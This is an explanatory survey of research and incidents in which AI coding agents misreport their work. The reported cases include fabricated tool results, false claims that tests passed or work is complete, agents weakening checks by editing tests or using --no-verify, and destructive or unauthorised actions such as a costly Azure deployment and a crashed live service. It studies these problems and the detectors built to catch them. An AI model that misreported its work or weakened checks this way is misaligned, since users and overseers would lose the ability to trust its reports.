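The missing reasoning can explain why o3 defended the claim, but not why o3 made it. Transluce also found that o-series models claimed to use a code tool more often than OpenAI's GPT models did. Reasoning training could explain this difference, although the two families also differ in other ways. In OpenAI's tests on questions about people, o3 made more claims overall than the earlier o1, so it produced more correct claims and more invented ones. Making more claims could also make false claims about code more common, but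 those tests did not involve running code.

The released o3 has a Python tool. Such a tool lets a model truthfully report running a test, but the model can still report a test it did not run.

### Tool calls that never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often models claim tool results or actions without obtaining any tool output. The study gave 13 models simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and logged every call. It counted a run as fabricated if the model obtained no tool output but its final answer still stated a result or action that only a tool could have provided. Refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders and statements of intent did not count.

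The table shows nine of the models. The third column of figures gives the number of runs that had no call and in which a language-model judge found a fabricated result. The last column gives the results of applying the fixed rule to all runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with no tool call | Fabricated among those, by judge | Fabricated among all runs, by rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 126 | 97 | 42.5 |
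| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 131 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 81 | 46 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 200 | 78 | 52 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 29 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 28 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 24 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

How often a model reports a check it did not make depends on how often it skips the tool and how often it then reports a result anyway. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 runs but reported a result in only 29 of them. GPT-4.1-mini skipped the tool far less often, but when it did, it almost always reported a result.

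The rule rarely flags a run that the judge would clear, but it finds only about two thirds of the runs that the judge flags, so its rates are lower bounds. The judge's figures are provisional because no person has labelled the runs yet.

These runs came from an experiment in which Gurram's software altered one argument of the first tool call, such as the name of a city. The alteration could not have caused the fabrications in runs without a call, because there was nothing to alter. Seven of the models also did tasks with no alteration. By a slightly different count, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated in 51.0% of its runs on those tasks, and the other six models in 0% to 12.7% of theirs.

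All of these models are old now, and none of the simulated tools ran code, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current coding agent will report about its tests. The cause Gurram found is more useful because it lies partly in the harness.

### An answer in the same reply as the request

In the harness, models had to write tool calls as ordinary text. A line beginning "Action" called a tool, and a line beginning "Final Answer" finished the run. If one reply contained both, the harness took the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action.

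Suppose the manager's agent writes a request to run `overdue.py` and, in the same reply, states that the script found twelve late invoices. The harness discards the request and passes the statement about the invoices to the manager. The agent did ask for the script to run, but it wrote the result before any output could come back.

Among the commercial models, 469 runs had no executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. This misleads the user, as o3 did when it claimed to have used a laptop that did not exist, but here the model had a real tool and tried to use it. The harness let it keep writing when it should have waited for the result.

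A harness can prevent this by stopping the model once it writes an action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an unexecuted action. Structured tool calls also help because they end the reply. Qwen2.5 14B called a tool in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% when it could use structured calls. Some runs still had no call, and a better format cannot help when the model doesn't try to run a test.

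### Simulated and real tools

Gurram also tested whether fabrication was a side effect of simulated tools. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real tools. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.2, within the 10-point margin that Gurram had set in advance for treating the conditions as equivalent. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with a rate 8.8 points lower when the tools were real.

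The small difference is unsurprising, because real tools can improve the information a model gets from a call, but the model usually decides whether to make the call before it receives any output. In 33 pairs of runs, only one of the two was fabricated. In 23 of those pairs, the model had called a tool in one run and not in the other.

This comparison used a looser definition of fabrication, which counted any confident answer given without a successful tool call. A model that correctly answered an easy question from memory would count, even if it never claimed to have looked anything up. The 11.6% is therefore not the share of runs in which a model lied about using a tool.

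### What a reader of the answer can miss

Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs as correct or incorrect. They saw descriptions of the tasks, but not the results that the tools should have returned. Gurram compared their majority label with an automatic check of the logs, which was possible for 85 runs, and found 18 disagreements. In eight of these, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result, and the labellers had accepted it.

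Automatic scoring can make the same mistake on a larger scale. A simple text comparison rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the tool calls and the reported values, 5.6% were correct.

A safeguard that compares an answer with tool output has a similar gap, because there is no output to compare if the agent never called the tool. A harness would first have to check that the agent made the call.

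### Reports on code that changed after its last run

Coding agents that run their code can still vouch for a version they never ran. *AgentSWE* audited the final reports of agents that had built a new agent from a written request (Creation) or improved an existing one (Optimization). It compared each report with the agent's actions, its files, and the feedback it received.

| | Creation | Optimization |
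|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that asserted completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of those, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

In four of the six contradicted Creation reports, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol built an agent for repairing software and reported that the final version of the main program produced the required output on both sample cases. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

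An agent can make this error without inventing a run. It might tidy a script after its last successful run and then write that the script works. That claim may be true, but the agent has no evidence for it.

The other two Creation reports contradicted evidence that the agent had already received. Qwen3.6 wrote that its web research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, both sample cases had scored 5 out of 100 and, according to the feedback, had no matching citations.

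Contradictions were a minority even among the reports that claimed completion (9 of 40), though the audit's narrow rule excludes claims that merely lack support. Language models proposed the labels, and the researchers then reviewed them. The sample is too small to conclude that admissions of failure are always accurate, although an agent plausibly has less to misstate when it admits that the work is unfinished.

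Most of the bad work came with reports that were consistent with the records. Eleven Creation runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the sample cases, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. An accurate report of the development scores would not have revealed the poor results on hidden cases.

In a third part of AgentSWE, coding agents added features to existing agents. Of the 33 modified agents that reached testing, 13 reported at least one outcome that their own records contradicted. One reported that a change to the user's files had been applied exactly once, but the log showed that it had never been applied.

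### Two tests with lower rates

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared the final messages of newer coding agents with their command logs. Parikh tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and eleven models in the OpenCode harness. Each agent did six small tasks three times, for a total of 18 runs.

One count covers three lapses: claiming that tests pass without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while saying almost nothing about the edits. Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs and Claude Code in two. Most of the other agents never did.

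The count pools the three kinds of lapse, so it does not show how many of Gemini CLI's five were false claims about tests. An occasional lapse can also fail to appear in 18 runs. An agent that made a false claim in 15% of its runs would have about a 5% chance of making none in 18.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, recorded more runs for each agent. The agents worked on small web applications in three steps and ended each step with a message about the work. For Claude Code and Codex CLI, Dhuri could read the commands in the logs. Both had run the test suite before each of their 288 final messages, 267 of which claimed that the tests passed. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex used GPT-6.1 Sol, both recent models.

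The result rules out the simplest kind of false report, claiming a test run that never happened, for those two agents on those tasks. The agents could still have made the kind of false report that AgentSWE found, because any test run before the final message would count, even if the agent edited the code afterwards. The applications were also small, with main files of 57 to 123 lines, and their tests were easy to run.

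The 288 messages come only from Claude Code and Codex. The other two agents in Dhuri's study also claimed passing tests, Gemini CLI in 80 of 108 steps and OpenCode in 93 of 108, but the check of test commands did not cover them. Gemini CLI's output gave the number of tool calls but not the commands. Gemini CLI also had the most lapses in Parikh's study, so the clean result for Claude Code and Codex should not be extended to it.

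Reports could mislead even when Codex had actually run the tests. In 11 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and that all tests passed, but fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests passed. Dhuri calls these over-claims, which refers only to the claim of completion, since the tests Codex had written did pass.

All 11 steps came from runs in which Codex had a file of general coding rules. One rule required a unique key on requests that a program might send twice, such as payments, so that they would be processed only once. Codex applied the rule more widely than the tasks required. In one step, it built a function for issuing access keys that rejected any request without the unique key. The function passed all 17 visible tests but only one of three hidden tests, because the hidden tests never sent the unique key.

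Codex stated the new requirement in its message, so a careful reader could have noticed it. The code and the agent's tests contained the same misreading. The 11 cases are not independent, because the misreading arose in four projects and later steps inherited it from earlier ones. Without the rules file, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests at the final step.

### Files that agents did not open

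Claims about reading files seem to be misleading much more often. For OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent missed at least one file. Of those runs, 80.4% ended with a misleading report, which works out to about 55% of all runs.

Explicit claims of a complete review, made in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, account for only some of these misleading reports. In at least another 27.6% of the incomplete runs, the report must have misled in some other way. A report can mislead without containing a false sentence, for example by summarising a whole folder when the agent opened only part of it.

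The 80.4% does not apply to claims about running code, because it is a share of runs in which the agent had already left something out. A comparable figure for tests would require runs in which the agent had not tested, and Dhuri found none among the 288 for Claude Code and Codex.

Reviewing files and running a test suite also leave different traces in the conversation. A review of forty files takes many separate steps, and an agent can lose count and skip three of them without getting an error message. A test suite often needs only a single command, which returns a list of passes and failures. If the agent never ran the command, the conversation contains no such list.

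A closer comparison would be an agent that runs only some of a project's tests but reports that the whole suite passes. Here too the agent has done part of the work and gets no signal about what it left out. OverclaimBench makes this kind of error plausible for testing, but measuring how often it happens would require comparing the tests that ran with those the report describes.

### When the agent cannot test

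Sometimes an agent has a good reason not to run its code. In some ImpasseBench conditions, for example, the agent can edit files but cannot run tests. A report of success would then be unsupported, but stopping without a patch could leave a correct repair unsubmitted.

The benchmark also lets the agent submit its work marked as unverified. The patch may be identical to one that another agent submits with a claim of success, but the user knows from the mark to test it before relying on it.

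In ImpasseBench, the researchers did not audit most of the agents' claims to have verified something. An agent that chose the right way to end a task may therefore still have made false statements about its checks in the same report.

Two runs in Dhuri's study show how agents can handle an obstacle without a formal option of this kind. In both, a project file recommended a package that does not exist, although Python's standard library was enough for the task. On one task, Codex added the package. It began its message by saying that both functions were implemented, but also reported that its own tests failed because the package was missing. On another, Claude Code began by saying that the two functions were not implemented and asked the user to decide what to do.

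Codex had disclosed the failure, but Dhuri counted its message as an over-claim because a user who read only the opening would have been misled. Dhuri first counted Claude Code's message as an over-claim too, but reversed the decision after rereading it. A separate field for "unverified" would make such messages easier to classify and harder for a hurried user to misread.

Warnings don't affect the results of hidden tests, but AgentSWE includes a task about crash recovery in which up to 10 of 100 points depend on whether the delivered agent reports its results honestly. In one test, the agent that GPT-5.6 Sol built achieved none of the five required outcomes and acknowledged this. It received 2 points for honesty, the most the scoring rules allowed because the work had failed, and scored 4 out of 100 overall.

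## Records of coding agents in everyday use

Researchers chose the tasks in the tests of false reports, and most were small. Logs of ordinary work record what agents report when people bring their own projects. One of the largest public collections, SWE-chat, contains sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents through a logging tool. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes 6,000 sessions, with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls.

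Three of the studies below use SWE-chat, so their results are not independent. Claude models produced nearly all of the responses in SWE-chat. The logs come from developers' public repositories, and a session's log may never appear if the developer abandons the work, so the sessions that went worst are probably underrepresented.

### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. They excluded messages that were not accounts of work or that they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second researcher checked the labels.

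A claim was again unsupported if the records contradicted it or did not establish it, but a missing test alone did not make it unsupported. If an agent says it has added a function and the file contains that function, the claim is supported, even if nobody has run the code. When the evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved.

They found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%.

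| Unsupported claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 273 | 62.76% |
| 1 | 62 | 14.25% |
| 2 | 43 | 9.89% |
| 3 or more | 57 | 13.10% |

The share of individual claims that were unsupported is lower. Figures from a later test in the same paper imply that it was about a fifth, or 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict. Reports with one or two unsupported claims account for at most 148 of the 484, so the 57 reports with three or more must average about six each.

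Some of these claims would do little harm. One agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a "Load more" button. Another made a counting error in a comparison of two folders, but the comparison was still usable. The 37.24% is therefore not the share of reports that would lead a user into a serious mistake.

The true share of reports with an unsupported claim could be higher, because a report whose only doubtful claims stayed unresolved counts as having no unsupported claims. Taking one report per session gives a session with twenty reports the same weight as a session with one. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

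### What agents get wrong about their work

To study the errors more closely, Yang and colleagues built a separate collection of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. They classified 339 claims from 258 cases but could not resolve another 56 because the records did not show the state of the work. Because the collection includes only disputed claims, it can show what kinds of mistakes agents make but not how often they make them.

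| Kind of problem | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised that a search would show every serious finding, but the search page still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio function for a silence that its tests had not traced to any single cause |
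| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the healthy result belonged to an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims have more than one problem.

The researchers counted 13 claims that misstated what the agent had done and 21 that misstated the result of a check, together at most a tenth of the collection. In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and style, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent wrote "All clean", but Biome can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later run found one.

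Far more often, the agent had actually done some work and then overstated what it had achieved. This fits Dhuri's logs, in which Claude Code and Codex always ran the tests before reporting on them. The method of selection may exaggerate the pattern, because a user notices at once when a feature doesn't work but would have to read the log to notice that a test never ran.

The 235 overstatements include 110 claims that work was complete when a required part was missing, 71 claims about conditions the code did not handle, and 56 claims in which an intermediate result was treated as proof that something worked.

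One of these 56 concerned a program that kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the user objected.

The routine divided a file of database commands into chunks and threw away any chunk that began with a comment. A simplified chunk might look like this:

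```sql
-- Stores one row per invoice
CREATE TABLE invoices (id INTEGER, amount INTEGER);
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, and the second creates the table. Every chunk in the file began with a comment, so the routine discarded every command and created no tables. The agent had made the edit it described, and the program called the routine, but that didn't mean any table existed. Listing the tables after the call would have shown whether they existed.

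In another case, an agent tried to fix a plugin that hung on startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program that normally loads it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung again when the user tried it in the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest an accurate report that gives the result with the stand-in and says that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

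### The cost of correcting a claim

After a report with a disputed claim, users and agents needed an average of 4.3 further user turns to deal with the problem, and the agents' responses and tool calls took an average of 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raise the averages. A tenth of the cases took more than about 32 minutes.

These figures cover 286 cases and include much of the work that the agent had left undone, so the average does not measure the extra work caused by a false statement. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong branch of a project, and reported "Done". It then had to find the right branch and send the changes again. That work would have been necessary even after an honest report, but the user would have known about it sooner.

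The figures also exclude the time a user spends reading, checking and deciding what to write, and 28 of the 286 cases lack some of the timing records. They omit claims that nobody challenged, which may do the most harm if the error surfaces weeks later.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. When the researchers left out each user's first objection, the share was still 30.71%. The false claims may explain only part of the difference, because a broken program annoys users even when the agent describes it honestly, and the researchers did not match the comparison sessions for failures.

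### Comparing claims with the trajectory

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to look for unsupported claims automatically. It receives a complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, searches the records for evidence about each, and returns a verdict with relevant excerpts and reasons. The categories from the disputed claims guide the search. For example, if an agent writes that a fix is live, FaithDetector should check which version the evidence describes.

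The researchers tested it on claims from the random sample. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
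| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Of FaithDetector's flags, 90.93% were right (its precision), and it flagged 86.98% of the unsupported claims (its recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.9093 × 0.8698 / (0.9093 + 0.8698) ≈ 0.889

The same calculation for supported claims gives 97.21%, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two results. This keeps supported claims, which are about four times as common, from dominating the score.

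The reviewers in BOBA-Bench judged whether code was correct, and they were right only 53% of the time. FaithDetector has an easier task because it only checks whether the records support a statement.

One false alarm shows how much the results depend on the rules for judging claims. An agent reported that `npm install` had created a file. The command normally creates this file, which had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked at the file afterwards.

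Errors in the test's labels may also favour FaithDetector, because the same research team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector. The score leaves out claims that the annotators could not resolve, which would probably be the hardest for software too. FaithDetector can only read the records, so it could have caught the database error only if the trajectory already contained the faulty routine or a list of the tables.

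### Overselling across whole sessions

Transluce, the lab that tested o3, used a broader definition in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports, and if it could easily have made an accurate statement instead. Claude Opus 5 judged each session by its worst moment, so a misleading claim counted even if the agent later corrected it.

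| Sessions | Number | Oversold | Severely oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case is severe if it has serious consequences, such as an untested change going live, or if it is flagrant, as when an agent invents test results.

The 34.7% and the 37.24% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. A session usually contains several reports, so it has more chances to include an unsupported claim than a single report does. On the other hand, Transluce's judge ignored claims too minor to mislead anyone.

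In one ordinary case, a website was missing a menu link. The agent wrote the link, published the site and requested the page, but the site redirected it to a sign-in screen. The agent never saw the menu, yet it listed the link under "Verified working". Transluce counts this as overselling but calls it a close decision, because the agent had good reason to expect the link to be there. The user could also check by looking at the page.

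In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about the design of a product. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times, each with a message that the user had answered. After every question, the agent wrote down a specific choice, and it saved them all as the user's decisions for other agents to follow. The tool's feedback falsely indicated success and contained no information about what the user wanted.

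The rates in the two sets of sessions differ sixfold, but the users, tasks and models also differed, so the cause is unclear. The SWE-chat result mostly reflects one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 sessions. It oversold in 34.5% of its sessions, while the newer Opus 4.7 did so in 17.4% of 46 sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models this way, because people use them for different tasks.

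Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check on their own work without permission, and found this in 14.7% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions. Some agents edited a failing test instead of the code. Passing a loosened test is weaker evidence that the code works. Other agents added `--no-verify` to a commit, which makes the version-control program Git skip checks that a project runs before saving changes. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of sessions, and almost half of them came from one user, whose projects had unusually detailed rules for reviewing code.

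### Problems that users raised

Tang, Chen and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as files in a project. The researchers counted a problem only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation.

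GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass discarded almost half, often because the developer had not complained or because the evidence was missing from the log, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with each of five problems. An episode can have several.

| Problem | All episodes | Code editors | Command line |
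|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| The agent misread the request | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| The agent misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| The agent wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| The agent issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

The 22.58% is a share of the 16,118 episodes, not of sessions or reports, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, they would cover less than 18% of the sessions.

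The disputed claims that Yang and colleagues analysed came from 1,221 of these episodes. If those are all the episodes of this kind in SWE-chat, users objected to a false report in at most 21% of its sessions. Yet 37.24% of the random sample contained an unsupported claim, even though it included only one report per session. Many unsupported claims therefore seem to pass without an objection. Some users may have noticed them and repaired the code without telling the agent, which the logs would not record.

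Malformed commands may be rare in the table because the shell reports many of them immediately, so the agent can correct them before the user has reason to complain. Among malformed-command episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected about a fifth without the user's help, compared with 3% for all kinds of problem. (Tang and colleagues describe the first figure as a share of all malformed-command episodes, but it matches their totals only as a share of the resolved ones.) Across all problems, 91.49% of visible resolutions followed an objection from the user. The method nearly guarantees such a high share, because the data include only episodes with pushback.

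Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, while misreported work made up a growing share of episodes. The number of false reports per turn could still have fallen. In a hypothetical case, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per 1,000 turns and the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 12.5 per 1,000 turns.

The rise in misreporting's share of problems is also uncertain, because later months contain more command-line sessions, where that share is higher. When the researchers analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The shift towards the command line could also exaggerate the overall improvement, because command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per turn, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions.

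Over the same period, the share of episodes with faulty code fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, since honest reporting is harder to measure than correct code. Models, tools and users all changed during those months, so the trend does not show whether training was the cause.

### Failures reported on GitHub

Developers also report failures in public issue trackers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure during ordinary work. The vote left 789 issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them.

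The researchers rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity. More than 65% arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. The most common risks included deception, violated instructions, destructive operations and unauthorised actions. The researchers' categories include fabricated evidence and claims about actions that the agent did not take.

One developer reported that an agent had set up a database for a small development project in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The agent chose a version that cost $375 a month and created duplicates of other services. Azure accepted the configuration and everything deployed, so no error message revealed the mistake. The developer found it six months later in a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

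Another developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the service would not start. It then said it had undone the change and that a file comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there. It also added an Amazon library that did not work in that service's environment, and the live service crashed. A registry lookup would not have caught this problem, because the library was real.

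These reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions users ran in the same period. People are also more likely to file an issue after losing data or money than after an agent miscounts some files, which partly explains the high share of severe cases. Users who believe an agent's false report have no reason to file an issue. The accounts usually give only the user's side, without the full trajectory that would confirm what the agent did.

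### Measurements by model developers

Developers can search their own traffic instead of depending on complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then labelled unwanted behaviour in the new replies. OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation on its staff's coding traffic.

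In the coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates stayed low. Smyth and colleagues note that the card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest bar in the card's chart represents 0.00251 of coding tasks, about one in 400. If the chart includes overclaiming, the overclaiming rate was no higher than that.

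That ceiling is less than a hundredth of the 37.24% from SWE-chat, but the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's agents report their work a hundred times more accurately. OpenAI's employees may give clearer instructions and work on projects with better tests, and Transluce's own sessions also had a much lower rate than SWE-chat's. The rate also depends on how serious a misstatement must be to count. A monitor that looks for clear misconduct would not flag an agent that called a list with a button "infinite scroll". Under Transluce's stricter standard, severe overselling occurred in only 0.1% of its own sessions.

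Models sometimes reason about how someone will grade them, which can change what they do. OpenAI found very little of this reasoning in its simulated deployments and much more in some other tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. This is an advantage of simulated deployment over laboratory tests, because the replies are less likely to be tailored to a grader.

Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic also measures "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can assign parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and pass on their claims without verifying them. The main agent then depends on a report, just as a user does. To check such a claim, a person or a program like FaithDetector would need the subagent's own trajectory, because the main agent's trajectory may contain only the subagent's summary.

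## Two incident reports from July 2025

Most of the false reports described so far overstate success, but agents can also make unsupported claims of failure. In two incidents that drew wide attention in July 2025, a coding agent told its user that data was permanently lost, but both users apparently got their data back.

One incident involved Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer, according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025). Gupta was comparing the agent with Claude Code on a folder of coding experiments, and later published an analysis of the session and filed a bug report on GitHub.

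### The commands and the missing folder

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". The agent could not rename a folder while working inside it. As WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts, it proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. A Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on the website frontpage, quotes the two main commands:

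```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the folder one level up, which here was the desktop. The first command should create a folder there, and the second should move every file into it.

In Gupta's account, `mkdir` failed, but the agent treated it as successful and went on to run the `move` command. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's blog post about recovering from agents' mistakes, adds that the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files in it, and declared this stage complete. Some subfolders remained because `move *` moves only files, so the agent tried to move the subfolders separately.

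Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the move. The agent searched for the folder but could not find it either. In its closing message, it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the later moves had sent the files to an unknown location. It added that it could not search outside the project folder, but still told Gupta that it had lost the data and that the failure was irreversible.

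### How a move can overwrite files

Gupta's explanation for the loss starts with the Windows `move` command, which both moves and renames files. Suppose the manager wants to put last year's invoice files into a folder called `paid`, one level up, and the agent runs `move january.csv ..\paid`. If the folder exists, the file goes into it and keeps its name. If nothing called `paid` exists there, Windows moves the file up one level and renames it `paid`, without an error message.

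The next command, `move february.csv ..\paid`, points to a file instead of a folder. If Windows replaces that file, the January invoices are gone, and after twelve such commands the manager has a single file called `paid` that contains the December invoices.

A backslash at the end of the destination prevents this. One participant in the Hacker News discussion showed that a command ending in a name like `..\paid\` stops with an error when the folder is missing.

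Gupta applied the same reasoning to `move *` and concluded that Windows had moved each file separately to the same missing folder name, so each file overwrote the previous one and only the last remained. WinBuzzer repeated this explanation, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025) describes the files as permanently deleted.

### The files turn up

Other participants in the discussion doubted the explanation. Two wrote that when the destination is missing, `move *` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" instead of overwriting files one after another. Another claimed that Windows creates the missing folder. These claims contradict each other, but the files would survive under either one.

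Another problem was that Windows normally asks before it overwrites a file, although one participant pointed out that it doesn't when the command comes from a batch file, a saved list of commands. Overwriting would also have left one file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop, but a participant who read the session's output found no sign of it.

The last comment in the frontpage copy quotes a later GitHub message from Gupta. He wrote that he had found the files in the root (top level) of the C: drive after a deeper search, and he apologised for raising the alarm. He still considered the bug valid from a user's point of view, but much less severe. The quotation is second-hand, but the commenter linked to the original, and Gupta retracts his own claim that the files were deleted. This makes it better evidence about the files than the earlier analysis, which had inferred that they were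 gone.

One participant had already suggested that `mkdir` succeeded, but that the harness ran the commands from another location, so the two dots led to a different place from the one the agent expected. Finding the files on the C: drive fits this theory but does not prove it, since the quoted message does not mention whether they were inside a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. If the theory is right, the agent was wrong that `mkdir` had failed, though it was right that the files were in an unknown location.

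Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. He later wrote that answers from Gemini and Claude had misled him. His account of the agent's unchecked command therefore seems to have relied on an explanation he had not tested. A one-minute test, moving three unimportant files to a missing folder, would have shown whether `move *` overwrites them.

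Press coverage added little independent evidence, since all of it goes back to one user and one session. Mashable reached Gupta through an X profile that matched the GitHub account, which helps confirm who wrote the post but not what happened on the disk. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* passed on Mashable's report, and WinBuzzer relied on Gupta's analysis. Gupta's original post was gone by the time Vanlightly wrote about it. WinBuzzer's article contains no technical explanation from Google, whose engineers were well placed to say where the harness ran the commands.

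### One command before the move

The agent did check its work by looking in the source folder, but an empty source folder shows only that the files have left, not where they went. The command `dir ..` lists the folder one level up without changing anything, and prints that folder's full path at the top. If the agent had run it between `mkdir` and `move`, the output would have shown which of the possibilities was true.

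| What happened | Old folder after the move | `dir ..` before the move |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` created the folder on the desktop | No files | The desktop, with the new folder |
| `mkdir` failed, and the moves overwrote one file | No files | The desktop, without the new folder |
| `mkdir` created the folder somewhere else | No files | A different location, with its path |

The middle row follows Gupta's original explanation. In the last row, the agent would also have had to compare the path with the one it expected. Checking only whether `..\anuraag_xyz project` exists could have given false reassurance, because `..` would have led to the same wrong place again, where the folder would have existed.

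WinBuzzer reports that Gupta faulted the agent for skipping this kind of "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. That criticism holds whether `mkdir` failed or created the folder elsewhere. The check would have been most useful before the move, while every file was still in its original place.

A file-management tutorial for Gemini CLI similarly advises users to reread a file after an edit or, better, to run the project's tests. The equivalent check after a move is to list the destination directory.

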